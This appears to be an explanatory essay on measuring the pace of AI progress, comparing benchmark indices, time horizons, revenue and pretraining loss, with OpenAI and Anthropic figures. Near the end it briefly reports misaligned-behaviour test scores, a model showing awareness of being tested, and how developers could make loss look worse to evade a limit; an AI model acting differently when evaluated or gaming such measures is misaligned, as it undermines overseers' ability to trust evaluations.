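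Real benchmarks have different slopes. If two questions have slopes of 0.5 and 2, one unit of ability multiplies the odds by 1.6 on the first and by 7.4 on the second, so the questions in effect measure ability in different units. Researchers could discard questions until the slopes match, but a good fit would then prove little because they would have chosen the data to fit the model. Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure how well models answer maths questions, and equal steps on that scale may not be equal steps in mathematical ability.

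Mokken scaling assumes only that a more capable model is at least as likely as a less capable one to succeed on each question. Almost every benchmark meets this assumption, but the method gives only the order of the models. The four invented models could have abilities of −2, 0, 2 and 4, or of 1, 2, 3 and 100.

Michell also pointed out that better questions can remove the information needed to measure distances on the scale. Suppose each of ten questions has a sharp threshold, below which a model always fails and above which it always succeeds. A model that passes seven is between the seventh and eighth thresholds, but the results don't show how far apart the thresholds are. All the information about distance comes from questions that models sometimes get right and sometimes wrong. Lewis replies that a chance of success is more informative than a strict pass or fail, so sharper questions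 may not be better. But this reply holds only if the variation comes from the models' ability and not from noise, such as careless grading.

### Useful without being true

Several readers objected to the argument in the comments on Lewis's post. One says that scientists and engineers list the outcomes they need to know and the things they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep testing it. By that standard, an index only has to predict well. The same commenter finds general capability too broad a question and would rather ask how likely a model is to complete a task that takes a skilled person a week. Another says that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. If so, the problem is mostly how other people quote the metrics.

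Lewis accepts that researchers get sensible results from averaging IQ scores and using them in regressions, even though IQ points may not mark equal steps in intelligence. But if some outcome improves faster and faster as IQ rises, either intelligence has increasing returns or the IQ scale compresses the differences among people at the top, and the data fit both explanations. Whether AI progress is accelerating is also a question about the shape of a curve, so an index can be a good forecasting tool and still be a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up.

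It is also possible to put limits on the distortion. Suppose that an index point is worth at least m and at most M units of real capability anywhere on the scale, and let k = M/m. A gain of n points is then worth between mn and Mn. If the measured pace rose by a factor of r, the real factor lies between

r / k and r × k

Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 as before. If the amount of progress that one ECI point represents varies by a factor of up to 1.5, the real speed-up is between 1.2 and 2.8. For progress to have been steady, that amount would have to vary by a factor of at least 1.85. Anyone who finds that much variation implausible can accept that progress sped up, even if ECI points are not exactly equal.

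Nobody knows k, but analysts can test how much the result depends on their assumptions. They can refit the index with other link functions, or score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, since those couldn't have been tailored to it. If the speed-up disappeared in such a test, that would be strong evidence against it. Finding it again would be weaker evidence in its favour, because all the versions could share the same distortion.

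### The example of temperature

Early thermometers had problems much like those of benchmarks. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people want to measure, so each thermometer has a floor or a ceiling. Neither liquid expands evenly, so a mercury scale and an alcohol scale that agree at 0 and 100 degrees disagree in between. Lewis cites the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* on how scientists overcame these problems. They used imperfect instruments to develop theories of heat, used those theories to build better instruments, and repeated the process many times.

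AI researchers might do the same. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls in a regular pattern as computing power increases. Lewis suggests that effective compute, the computing power an older method would need to match a newer model, could play the part that the ideal heat engine played in the theory of heat. Effective compute has a true zero and equal units, but a model trained with ten times as much of it isn't necessarily ten times as capable.

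He is still doubtful. Early thermometers gave only slightly different readings, whereas some measures of AI rise in a straight line and others exponentially. Scientists could calibrate thermometers against the freezing and boiling points of water, but AI has few such fixed points because designers choose benchmarks to suit current models. People also roughly agreed about what was hot or cold, while their intuitions about AI differ widely.

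Even if researchers agreed on a scale for AI capability, the question of pace might remain partly open. Physicists agree on the size of a degree, but as a commenter points out, cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Whether equal steps in temperature count as equal achievements depends on the purpose.

### Working time and money

Human working time has a true zero and equal units, but using it to measure capability has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. Lewis notes that, in minutes, the step between these two versions is larger than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same is true of any step that more than doubles the time horizon. He therefore prefers the logarithm of the time horizon, since human task times seem to grow exponentially with difficulty.

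Working time also depends on who does the task. On tasks taken from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired. Using the engineers' times throughout would shorten every horizon but might not change the doubling time.

Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure. What customers pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the new model is. People also understand the importance of economic figures, such as a doubling of unemployment, without the explanation that an ECI of 300 would need.

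However, sales can exaggerate small differences in ability. Footballers who are slightly better than their rivals can earn many times as much. If one model completes 91% of jobs and another completes 90% at the same price, most customers may choose the first. Economic effects can also lag behind ability. METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain in 2025 and 2026, while the frontier time horizon rose from about one hour to about five.

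Revenue also has a ceiling. One commenter, who likes revenue as a measure, calculates that on the current trend Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Revenue growth would almost certainly slow before then, even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no benchmark questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare models by their pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss shows how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gave the actual next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of p, its loss on that token is

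loss = −ln p

The overall loss is the average over all tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 60% gives 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he argues that loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks, and can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested.

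He also published OpenAI's own figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the released models. On that line, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast.

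Replacing loss with perplexity would make little difference to this ratio. Between losses of 0.99 and 0.76, the slope of perplexity against loss varies by a factor of e^0.23, or 1.26, so the formula above gives a speed-up of at least 7.1/1.26, or 5.6. But capability could still be a much more strongly curved function of loss than perplexity is. According to 机器之心, METR also noted that the ECI had not accelerated by nearly as much.

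*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed gains all arrived at once from about March 2026. If this explains the bend, the slow and fast periods should be averaged together. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year, about twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one.

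The curve could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord raised this concern, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI used only a small amount of text from its own code. It also changed how its models split text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the figures may not be adjusted for this.

Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, either, which is above zero because no one can predict text perfectly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the problems that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.3, but almost half if it is 0.6.

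### Anthropic's two curves

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve next to its AECI scores. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared but their levels can't, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

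The table uses the figures that 机器之心 took from Anthropic's charts and converts the changes to yearly rates.

| Period | Models | Fall in loss per year | AECI points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 16 |
| February 2025 to June 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 | 0.022 | 22 |
| June to September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5.5 | 0.028 | 30 |

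Anthropic's loss did not improve for eight months and then began to improve, while its AECI improved the whole time. Both rates were roughly a third higher after June 2026, but three months is too short to establish a change of pace. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November had a loss of 0.225 and an AECI of 186.3. Ending the last row with that model instead of Opus 5.5 would raise the rate for loss to 0.060 and the rate for the AECI to 39, although part of that increase comes from comparing an unreleased model with a released one.

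Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks of using it to set limits. The most important for measuring pace is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produced reasoning models. OpenAI's models show how much this matters:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

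GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is 12 points behind o3 on the AECI. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. This is a worse failure than the one Lewis describes, because ranking by loss puts even the finished models in the wrong order.

Lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers even without reinforcement learning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model's perplexity gets worse if it becomes more confident without becoming sufficiently more accurate. For example, a model that answers nine of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, always with 99.9% confidence, has an average loss of 0.69 because of its single confident mistake. A model that answers only eight correctly, always with 80% confidence, has a lower average loss of 0.50.

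Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse to stay within a limit. According to 机器之心, he mentions changing the last phase of pretraining or using a different training objective. This would cost almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that would predict ordinary text badly because it never uses the letter Z. A company that wanted to lower its ECI, however, would have to release a worse product or lie.

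Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which could make them less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, while Fable 5.2, the largest, scored a lower 2.67. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested. Such a shift would also make loss a less informative measure of progress each year, because more of the improvement would happen after pretraining. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models, such as the ECI.

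### What survives a change of scale

Some statements about pace don't need an interval scale. Let y(t) be the frontier on some measure, L a particular level, and f any rescaling that keeps the order of models. Then

y(t) ≥ L exactly when f(y(t)) ≥ f(L)

The frontier therefore reaches a given level on the same date on every such scale. The order of the models and the number of months by which one developer trails another also stay the same.

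For example, suppose a rival copies the developer of the four invented models. The rival releases a model with an ability of 0 in year 4 and one with an ability of 2 six months later. The original developer reached those levels in years 2 and 3.

| Measure | Original developer's first gain ÷ second gain | Rival's delay, first model | Rival's delay, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 2.1 | 24 months | 18 months |
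| Hard benchmark | 0.2 | 24 months | 18 months |
| Ability (log-odds) | 1 | 24 months | 18 months |
| Time horizon (minutes) | 0.1 | 24 months | 18 months |

Depending on the scale, the original developer progressed twice as fast in the first year as in the second, equally fast in both, or much more slowly in the first. The rival's delay shrank by six months on all four measures, and its length is also the same on each.

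In the example, the rival went from an ability of 0 to 2 in six months, and the original developer took a year. Both covered the same distance, so the rival was twice as fast over that stretch on any scale. But this method can't show that the frontier itself has sped up, because the frontier passes each level for the first time only once.

Companies can be compared by how many months one trails another, which doesn't depend on how much a point is worth. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI in December 2024, and the next model to beat it was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025. Google was therefore about three and a half months behind at that level. On the AECI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026, two months after Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4.

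Both delays are less certain than they look. The 90% intervals for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, so their true order could be reversed. Anthropic also tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public settings, which may have made OpenAI look further behind than it was.
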